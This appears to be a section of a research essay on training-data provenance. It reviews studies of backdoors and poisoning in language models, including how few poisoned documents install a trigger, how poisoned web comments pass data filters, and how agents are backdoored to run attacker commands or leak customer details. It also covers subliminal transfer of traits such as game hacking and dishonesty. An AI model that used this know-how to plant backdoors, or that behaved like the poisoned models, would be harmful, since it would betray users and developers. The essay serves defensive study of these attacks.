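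Discarding a suspicious group also loses any good data in it. In *Towards trust-based data weighting in machine learning*, Murphy, Roedig and colleagues (2023) tried keeping such data but giving it less weight. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict Californian house prices and marked between 10% and 90% of the training records as suspect. Each suspect record had a 50% chance of having its location moved two degrees north. They gave suspect records a trust score of 1 and the rest a score of 10, and used these scores as training weights.

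When only a small part of the data was suspect, discarding it made the predictions little or no worse. When much of it was suspect, the weighted model predicted prices better than a model trained only on the clean records or one that treated all records equally. A second experiment, which predicted people's jobs from bank records, gave broadly similar results.

The design favoured weighting in two ways. About half of the suspect house records were unaltered, and the altered ones were wrong only about location, so the suspect data still contained plenty of useful information. The researchers also assigned the scores themselves, knowing which records they might have altered. A real data confidence fabric would have to use evidence about handling to infer which records might have been altered.

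Murphy suggested in the FOSDEM talk that developers could learn the weights for different security features from how well the resulting models perform. *Systematic Security Context Weighting for Trust Algorithms via AI/ML Model Performance Analysis* (Murphy, Sreenan and Roedig, 2025) takes up that idea. Like the grouping method, this approach would have trouble with a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

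Reducing the weight of poisoned data does not remove it either. If the firm gave the forty forged conversations a tenth of the normal weight, together they would count about as much as four ordinary conversations and would still teach the model to grant refunds in response to the odd ending.

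## How little bad data it takes to change a model

The forty forged conversations make up 0.04% of the appliance firm's archive of 100,000. If the firm bought a second archive of the same size with no forgeries, the share would halve, and the firm might assume that the danger had halved too. Researchers who studied poisoned pretraining data earlier made a similar assumption when they imagined an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. That is an enormous amount of text for a large model, so larger models seemed safer.

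In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption by varying the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean data separately. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and two universities.

### 250 documents at every model size

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including some of every size, trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, following a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. In this half, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were models of the two smallest sizes, trained on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or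 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents trained a model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. The researchers tested for this backdoor by giving each model 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of its output. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly garbled. The rise was over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

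The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The backdoor worked equally well even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20. If the attacker in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation about filters had to plant 420,000 tokens instead of 287,000, that would still be only 0.00042% of the training set.

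In follow-up tests that used less compute, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with poison that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had trained on. The model needed more poisoned texts when many were in the same training update, perhaps because it has to train on the poison in several separate updates to learn from it.

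Liu and Sharma's method of replaying a random 1% of updates protects least against poison packed into a few of them. In one of the German tests, four entirely poisoned updates were enough for the attack to work. A supplier who falsified only those four would avoid detection at that replay rate about 96% of the time. The attack would take about 4,000 poisoned texts instead of a few hundred, but a supplier who controls the training data can easily add them.

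The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, and used poisoned examples to make it comply when a trigger was present. They then fitted a formula to the results, where *n* is the total number of examples and *b* the number of poisoned ones:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

According to this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to succeed 80% of the time, and only three or four more in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the dataset.

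No single number of poisoned examples applies to every model. In one experiment, teaching GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, to switch to German with an 80% success rate took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. With the smallest dataset, changing the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) reduced the number needed from 90 to 20.

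Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it before post-training, but an attacker gains little from it beyond disruption. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned data. Thirteen billion parameters is also small by current standards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

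### Why an average trust score misses this

Suppose a dataset has ten million documents and 99.99% of them come from highly trusted sources. The other 0.01% is 1,000 documents, four times as many as it took to install a backdoor in every model size tested. If trusted documents score 1 and the rest score 0, the dataset's average score is 0.9999.

The average score is 1 − *b*/*N*, where *b* is the number of untrusted documents and *N* the total. Adding 990 million trusted documents would raise it from 0.9999 to 0.999999, but the 1,000 untrusted documents would still be there. If Souly and colleagues' result holds at that scale, those documents could do about as much harm as before, despite the firm's higher score.

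Averages work better for ordinary mistakes. If 30% of the model-written dialogues give the wrong refund period, the other 70% contradict them, and adding correct dialogues should help. A backdoor probably survives the addition of clean data because nothing in that data contradicts it. No genuine customer quotes an order number with the odd ending, so no genuine conversation teaches the model to refuse a refund when one appears.

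The minimum rule has a different weakness, which is that it would give the dataset the lowest level whether it contained one untrusted document or a million. A count is more informative, and the most useful count is the largest number of documents that any one party could have placed. A thousand documents from unconnected strangers are much less worrying than a thousand from one account. Since one person can run many accounts, the firm would also want to group documents by upload time and network address, where it has them.

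The firm shouldn't treat 250 as a safe limit. In some tests, far fewer examples were enough during fine-tuning, and a trusted source can still pass on poisoned data, as the broker did. Curation can also repeat documents. A pipeline like Olmo 3's may include a high-scoring web page up to seven times, so forty poisoned pages could appear 280 times in training. Repeated copies of one text may affect a model less than different texts would, but the count on a label should at least come from the final training mixture.

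### Comments on other people's websites

An attacker still has to get the documents into the dataset, and can do so by buying lapsed domains or timing edits to Wikipedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies another method, posting comments under other people's articles, which doesn't require control over the site.

They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025. In their own copy of the data, they replaced the comments they found with short poisoned ones. They then ran the pages through text extraction and the filters that the Allen Institute for AI used for Olmo 3's data. The last column below applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

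| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes basic rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

About 5.5% of pages pass the three filters, and the whole chain leaves about 0.13% of crawled pages. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference. Graf and colleagues point out that both figures exceed Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Olmo 3's data. The comparison is rough because their figures are shares of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's is a share of a finished dataset.

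The estimate is probably too high for an actual attack, because it treats every page with comments as open to the attacker. A separate, larger sample contained 372,883 pages with comments, but only 84,429 (23%) had a form that accepts comments without an account. Many sites also have moderators or spam filters. The researchers tested posting only on local copies of common website software, to avoid harming real sites. The estimate also depends on one set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

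At 0.13%, an attacker who tried pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Nearly all of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. The attacker would need only about 6,300 comments that sites accept, and software could post that many automatically.

But the poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain far less poisoned text than the 250 documents did, and neither study shows that 250 comments would install a backdoor.

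Advertisements also put outsiders' words on a page, but they don't reach the training data the same way. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's files. Browsers load advertisements by running scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them.

### Why a label on the site is not enough

The appliance firm might label a repair magazine's website "reliable" because editors check every article. A stranger could then post a comment under an article about dishwasher faults, recommending that readers bypass a safety switch. When text extraction combines the article and the comment into one plain-text document with one address, the site's label covers both, though it is accurate only for the text the editors checked. The magazine's signature wouldn't help either, because the magazine did serve the page with the comment on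 it.

The filters have the same weakness. They score the whole document, so a bad comment can get through if the article is good. This may explain why survival did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had got through.

Applying the low-water-mark rule to the whole page would give it the trust level of its least trusted contributor. That is safe, but the label would no longer reflect that editors had checked the article. The firm would do better to label the article and the comments separately, as SDMX allows for parts of an observation. It has to do this before extraction, while the page's code still marks where the comments begin.

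Graf and colleagues similarly suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages that anyone can post on, and compare each page with earlier captures to find text that outsiders have added. The comparison works only for pages that the crawler has captured before.

Rewriting also offers some protection, depending on the kind of poison. The researchers had a language model paraphrase poisoned pages, as some developers do to improve web text. Gibberish poison survived on 1.2% of pages, but claims that one company's product is better than another's survived on 65.3%. A developer who rewrites all its web text would therefore remove most poison of the kind Souly and colleagues tested but keep most of the false claims, in cleaner prose and with no hash to match them to the original page.

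### Whether later training removes the effect

Graf and colleagues also trained models on data in which poisoned comments made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. The comments praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

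Poison at 0.1% raised this rate by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, and by 19.0 points in the largest, with 1.3 billion. Using a hundredth as much poison only reduced the rise in the largest model to 11.2 points.

Next the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean instructions and conversations. Afterward, 7.4 of the 18.6 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 of the 19.0 points remained in the largest. The overall trend suggests that instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, but there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, so a difference of two or three points may be noise.

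Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on only clean data to make it an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger.

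With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the backdoor worked on 13.1% of test prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. The agent had 32 tries at each prompt, and the attack counted as a success if any one of them worked, so the chance on a single try was lower.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger and shifted a general preference, which ordinary instruction tuning may well undo. Hu and colleagues' backdoor had no effect unless the trigger appeared, and clean post-training data would rarely, if ever, contain it. Graf and colleagues also kept the poisoned share constant and gave larger models more data, while Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens. Neither trend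 is a safe guide to models hundreds of times larger.

Training that directly opposes the planted behaviour seems to work better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-switching model on 2,000 examples that taught it to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. A developer can train against behaviour it expects, such as compliance with harmful requests. But until the appliance firm knows about the forgeries, it has no reason to train its model to refuse refunds for order numbers with one particular ending.

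### Data for training agents

The appliance firm may later want its model to take actions as well as answer questions, for instance by looking up orders and issuing refunds. Developers often train such agents on recordings of another model doing similar work. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested how much poisoned data in these recordings it takes to corrupt an agent.

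One of their tests used a simulated online shop, where an agent handled customers' orders with software tools. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send a customer's personal details to an outside server. The training set held 4,000 clean examples. With 40 poisoned examples the backdoor never worked, with 80 it worked in 1% of tasks, and with 100 it worked in 97%. In a second test, agents clicked through websites, and the training set held about 45,000 examples. The smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225, and with 454 the backdoor worked 99% of the time.

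The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer watching only task success would not have noticed the poisoning. The researchers also screened the data with four models built to detect harmful content, but this did not help much. In the shop test, the best model flagged 7.8% of the poisoned examples and 51.8% of the clean ones.

Boisvert and colleagues also showed that an attacker can poison this kind of data without direct access to the dataset. The model that produces the recordings visits web pages and uses tools, some of which may belong to an attacker. In the experiment, text planted in these pages and tools led the model to misbehave, and the recordings of that misbehaviour became training examples. An agent trained on these examples followed the same planted text in 100% of shop tasks and about 92% of web tasks, compared with 17% and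 41% without that training.

The firm could make the recordings on its own machines, with a model it chose, and sign every file as it was written. A label reading "produced in-house" would then be true, even though the recordings also depend on every page and tool the model encountered. The low-water-mark rule handles this correctly if those pages and tools count as source texts, which means the firm has to log them for each recording.

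Someone can also publish a finished model with the backdoor already in it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned models as two ways to run an attacker's code through coding agents. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested the second way on coding agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters and found that it took much more poisoned data than the other results might suggest.

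The clean training set had about 2,400 examples. Adding poisoned examples equal to 10% of that number, or about 240, gave the attack some success on tasks like those in training but none on unfamiliar software projects. At 25%, or about 600 examples, average success rates on unfamiliar projects were between 33% and 63%, and at 50% they were between 84% and 95%. Needing this many poisoned examples would be a serious obstacle for someone who can only slip a few into another developer's data, but not for an attacker who trains and publishes the whole model, because they can use as many as they like.

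The backdoors also persisted through further training on clean tasks. Syros and colleagues used reinforcement learning to restore the coding ability that the poisoning had damaged, and the backdoor's success rate hardly changed. In Boisvert and colleagues' shop test, three rounds of reinforcement learning raised task success by about ten points and left the backdoor's success rate at 99.6%. In both cases the model was rewarded for completing tasks that never contained the trigger, so the training never penalised the backdoor.

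### Would forty conversations be enough?

The table shows how many poisoned items the main experiments used and whether the attacks succeeded. Percentages show how often an attack succeeded when the trigger was present.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Little or no effect | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Writing gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switching to German | | 50 to 90 (80%) |
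| Boisvert and colleagues, shop agent | Leaking customer details | 40 (0%), 80 (1%) | 100 (97%) |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web agent | Leaking the user's request | Fewer than 225 | 454 (99%) |
| Syros and colleagues, unfamiliar projects | Running a harmful command | About 240 (0%) | About 600 (33% to 63%) |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining with a rare trigger | Running a harmful command | 2,500 (1.4%) | About 500,000 (20%) |

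Hu and colleagues' row comes from single training runs of their largest model, and again counts a success if any of 32 tries worked.

These results support the first premise of the argument for trust labels, since a few hundred items or fewer changed the model in most of the experiments. But the number depends heavily on the task. Making an agent run a harmful command after a full course of clean post-training took thousands of times as many documents as making a model write gibberish. The trigger also matters, and in Boisvert and colleagues' web test, changing only the trigger text lowered the success rate from 98% to 8%.

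The agent experiments can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples mattered. Boisvert's and Syros's teams kept the clean data fixed while adding poison, so both rose together. The case for counting poisoned documents instead of measuring their percentage depends mostly on Souly and colleagues, who varied the number and the share independently.

For the appliance firm, forty forged conversations are close to the threshold. They would be more than enough according to the formula fitted to the 8-billion-parameter model, but forty had no effect in the shop test, which is the closest match to the firm's own use. The firm can't predict which result applies to its model. A second batch of sixty could take the attack from no effect to near-certain success, so the firm has reason to check what else came from the same account even if the first forty prove harmless.

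### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In all of these experiments, researchers poisoned their own models. Souly and colleagues state that their attack was incomplete because they did not show a backdoor surviving realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues did show a backdoor surviving it, but they put the poison directly into the training data instead of getting it there through the web. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would get through, without posting any on a live site. The studies cover each stage of an attack, but none of the researchers carried one out from a public web page to a model that people use.

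Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets and found no sign of earlier attacks through lapsed domains. This is some evidence that such attacks were not common, but the search covered only one method and ended before most of today's models existed.

A lack of known cases would be weak reassurance, because a successful backdoor is hard for developers to notice. Without the trigger, Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries. Their largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

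## When data looks harmless but its origin matters

Someone who knew what to look for could find the forty forged conversations by searching for the odd order numbers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that data can also change a model without containing anything about the change. They called this subliminal learning, and Nature published a version of their paper in 2026. In their experiments, a "teacher" model with some trait writes data on a subject unrelated to that trait. The researchers filter the data and train a "student" model on it, and the student picks up the trait.

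Subliminal learning tests whether inspection misses some harmful data and whether records of origin contain information that inspection misses, both of which the argument for trust labels assumes.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, to love owls and then had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest, without the instruction. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the copy then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Models with broadly harmful behaviour also passed that behaviour on through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with negative associations.

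Cloud and colleagues also had language models examine the lists for signs of the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), none of these methods found it. Shuffling the numbers among the answers, which kept every number but changed their order, sharply reduced the effect.

The effect also depended on the student model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the owl preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. As *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

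A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ. Its outputs then differ from the student's by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* describes how the outputs respond to a small change in each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

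Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

so the step cannot point away from the teacher, whatever the texts are about. Models with different starting weights have different versions of *J*, and the argument no longer holds. It also covers only teachers with altered weights, whereas the owl-loving teacher differed from its student only in its instructions, and it doesn't predict which traits will get through.

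### Ordinary sentences and more serious traits

Gisler's team tested data made of sentences, like the appliance firm's model-written dialogues. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about subjects such as microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning, and the researchers removed any that contained words linked to the animal. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the remaining paraphrases and, as a control, another copy on paraphrases by a teacher with no such instruction.

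Students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than the control did. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and between two and three points for elephants and wolves, and there was no significant effect for owls. The researchers then had the same teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as one calling them vicious bullies, and its students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often.

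Dubiński and colleagues tested traits closer to what worries developers than a harmless preference for an animal. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write number lists. A student trained on those lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names, though its training data contained no names or French. In another test, they made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its number lists tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of control teachers.

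Both students trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than its text alone. The researchers also transferred the French backdoor through text alone, but used 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000. A developer who buys finished text from a stranger therefore faces less risk than these percentages suggest.

### How much inspection can find

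In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can predict a dataset's effect on a model. They built 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets that read like ordinary training data but caused unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read examples from 64 of the datasets identified a resulting behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model did so in 86%. Their search for datasets favoured surprising effects, so neither figure applies directly to ordinary data.

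This problem has already affected a commercial model. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, so it trained the next version differently. Origin labels help only when somebody knows, or could find out, something bad about the origin. A label would probably not have prevented this case, because nobody had reason to distrust the dataset's source.

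Better tools can detect some hidden signals. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a detector for traits tied to particular words in a model's vocabulary. In the tested setting, it scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's audits don't reliably detect behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, so it leaves such behaviour to provenance and governance. Hadley and Gultepe found a faint trace of some teachers' traits by computing how each dataset would change the original model. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports that models without post-training can detect signals that an instructed classifier misses. An auditor would still have to decide, without knowing the right answers, how high a score is suspicious.

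These results support the claim that inspection misses some harm, especially when a person or a general-purpose model simply reads the data. They don't show that the signals are undetectable in principle.

### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of the experiments on open models used LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. It leaves each original weight matrix *W*₀ unchanged and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

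*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here α sets the size of the correction and *r*, the rank, limits how complicated it can be. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means learning about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning comes from LoRA fine-tuning. They trained student models on 10,000 number lists at many LoRA ranks. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and both were weaker at much lower or higher ranks. Neither preference transferred with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight.

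They also found that the student's instructions mattered. One student was trained with a standard opening message that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourites when given that message, but in only 0.9% when the message called it Qwen instead.

Feng, Springer and colleagues reply in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that the pattern across ranks came from using one learning rate for all of them, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng's team chose the best learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly, and the effect fell steadily as rank rose. With 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not have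 the same effect as adding new lists.

Other teams have also found the effect without LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo observed it in a fully fine-tuned model with 160 million parameters (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), fully fine-tuned students of a teacher model with a preference for cats still generated cats more often than the original model did. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes AI agents that found the same rise and fall across ranks as Nief's team did, and cites Feng's correction.

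The word "artifact" is therefore too strong, but much of the evidence from Nief and colleagues holds. LoRA makes the effect far stronger for a given amount of data, and changing the instructions can hide it. Feng and colleagues also picked the learning rates that made the trait most visible, so their percentages show what can happen more than what a typical developer would get. Together, these results suggest that a dataset can seem harmless in a small test and then change a model trained on more of it, and that a safety test with one set of instructions could miss a trait that appears with another.

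Choosing training settings that block the effect isn't straightforward either. Feng's team found that penalties for moving away from the original model often strengthened the transfer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a penalty that is strongest at the start of training and then fades weakened the transfer. The timing and kind of penalty may explain the difference.

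### What passes from teacher to student

If the numbers carried meaning, such as a cat lover's fondness for nines because cats have nine lives, an informed reader might learn to spot it. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether they do by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should blur meaningful associations, but the transferred preference grew 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama, two open models. They conclude that accidental connections within the model carry much of the signal, and that the signal transfers because the student has the same connections.

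Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how each teacher changed a student's preference for 30 related options, such as colours. A teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other option gained more than the teacher's own favourite, and the gains clustered among similar options. Purely accidental connections would not obviously produce such clusters, so noise is probably not the whole explanation. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known fault could therefore miss a related one.

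Tang and colleagues found that a student model can pick up its teacher's preference even when the two models don't share a starting point. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain of 35.3 points over a matched control. When the two models differed in their initial weights and in the order of their training data, 19% did, and the median gain among those was 0.8 points.

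The appliance firm pretrained its own model, which therefore doesn't share a starting point with the one that wrote the dialogues. On this evidence, the firm faces a much smaller risk than a firm that fine-tunes an open model on text from the same model family. A useful label for model-written data therefore records the exact model that wrote the data, the base model behind it and the instructions the model received.

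### Two identical datasets

Suppose the firm has two files of number lists that match byte for byte, one written by a safe model and the other by an unsafe model. If the firm trains the same starting model on each, with the same settings and the same random choices, it gets the same result twice because the training program receives identical input. The harm comes from a file's contents, and its origin is evidence about what it may contain.

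Tang's team ran an experiment close to this one. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then filled an unbiased model's lists with random numbers drawn at those frequencies. Although no biased model had written these lists, they kept 40% to 92% of the effect in the small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo family.

The evidence matters because the firm can't read the signal. Say that 30% of files from unsafe models would pass on a harmful trait and that 0.1% of files from safe models would. If one file in ten on the market comes from an unsafe model, an unlabelled file carries a risk of

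0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 3.1%

If every file passes inspection, passing doesn't change the firm's estimate of a file's risk. A reliable label changes that estimate to 30% or 0.1%, depending on the file's origin. But if a test could measure exactly what a file would do to the firm's model, the label would add no information about this risk once the firm had the result.

A label about a file's effects should apply to every file with the same contents. Suppose a firm has two files with the same hash but different authors. If it discovers that one corrupts its model, it has to reject both, even if the other came from a trusted supplier. A label stating who wrote one file does not apply to the other. A finding that a file is harmless holds only for the starting model and training settings used in the test.

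Origin also includes whoever chose the records. In a method called logit-linear selection, a model scores pairs of existing answers, one preferred and one rejected. A pair scores high if an instruction such as "You really love owls" would make the model favor the preferred answer more strongly over the rejected one. Feng's team kept the highest-scoring pairs from public datasets, including one from the question site Stack Exchange, and trained student models on them. The students acquired the owl preference in several settings, although no owl-loving model had written any of the data. Even if a label on each record correctly named its original author, only a label on the whole collection could reveal the bias.

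### Defences that compare sources

Labels that link records to their sources can also help remove an effect that nobody has identified. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) assumes that datasets from independent suppliers teach the same useful skill but have different faults. The method fine-tunes one copy of a model on each supplier's data. The copies then jointly write new answers to the training prompts, one token at a time, and a fresh model trains on those answers.

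Suppose the firm buys a second archive from another broker. A customer quotes an order number with the odd ending, and the model's next word will either grant or refuse the refund. The table shows invented probabilities for that word from the three models and from three ways of combining the two fine-tuned models.

| | Grants refund | Refuses refund |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 98% |
| Model trained on the poisoned archive | 90% | 10% |
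| Model trained on the second archive | 2% | 98% |
| Average of the two trained models | 46% | 54% |
| Lower probability for each word, rescaled to total 100% | 17% | 83% |
| Only the changes that both models made | 2% | 98% |

Averaging the probabilities lets one bad supplier have a large influence. Taking the lower probability reduces that influence, though rescaling restores some of it. The last rule ignores any change that only one supplier's data caused.

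Narang and colleagues tested the last rule on two sources that both taught a model to end its answers with a joke. Each source also contained number lists from a teacher model that favored pandas or eagles. The final model ended 86% of its answers with a joke, while its preference for the two animals rose by a total of only 0.55 percentage points. In a second test, they trained four models to classify users' requests and also trained up to three of them on bad medical advice. The final model classified about 87% of requests correctly, up from 66% before training, and gave bad medical answers 2.5% to 5% of the time.

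The method requires the firm to know which supplier each record came from, so it can't be used on a merged dataset without labels. It also fails if the suppliers share a fault. When the researchers required agreement from only three of the four models, bad medical answers rose from 1 in 80 with one bad source to 36 in 80 with three. One person posing as three suppliers could create the same agreement. The four sources in the medical test were controlled mixtures of the same material, so the results do not show that real suppliers differ enough for the method to work.

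Egan's team compare datasets from a single teacher instead. They fine-tune the same starting model separately on each dataset and record how its weights change. The skills learned vary between tasks, but a hidden trait should push the weights in much the same direction every time. They look for the most consistent direction by dividing the average change by its variability. In tests with seven new kinds of task, the method identified the teacher's favourite animal without any information about the trait. Removing that direction hardly affected performance on the tasks.

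Egan and colleagues' method would miss a trait that varies between datasets, and someone still has to work out whether the direction it finds represents a fault or a useful skill. The method also needs several datasets from the same teacher model, which a developer can collect only if each dataset's label names the model that wrote it.

### Model collapse

Even a model without hidden traits can degrade later models trained on its output. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in Nature how models deteriorate when each generation learns only from the previous generation's output, an effect they called model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

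When models are trained on other models' output, rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the firm's conversations mentions an obscure dishwasher part. If a model learns that frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 new conversations, the chance that none of them mentions the part is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained only on conversations that omit the part has no way to recover it. Even if the part survives the first round, each further generation could lose it.

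Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that keeping the original human data and adding each generation's output to it prevents the collapse. In their mathematical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed below about 1.64 (π²/6) times its first-generation level when the data accumulated. They saw the same contrast in small language models.

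Mixing in synthetic text can even help. Feiyang Kang and colleagues reported in 2025 that, with large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text trained models several times faster than ordinary text alone. But Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in simplified models, adding more data can eventually stop improving the result if even a small fixed share of the data is synthetic. The outcome depends on the quality of the synthetic text and on whether fresh human data keeps arriving.

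Developers deliberately use a lot of model-written data. More than half of Olmo 3's midtraining mixture, for example, was in entries marked as synthetic. Banning model-written data would discard useful material. A label lets developers control how much of the mixture is synthetic and protect the human originals from deletion. The label should also distinguish text that a model rephrased from text it invented, and state whether that model was trained on synthetic text.

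### Recognising model-written text without a label

Developers have to rely on detectors to identify unlabelled model-written text, and the accuracy of these detectors varies widely. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 after it recognised only 26% of model-written text in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Liam Dugan and colleagues found in 2024 that many detectors failed on text from unfamiliar models or after simple changes to the wording. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas reported in 2025 that the best commercial detector made almost no mistakes on longer passages. Newer models have since replaced those used in all these tests, so a developer would have to retest a detector on recent text.

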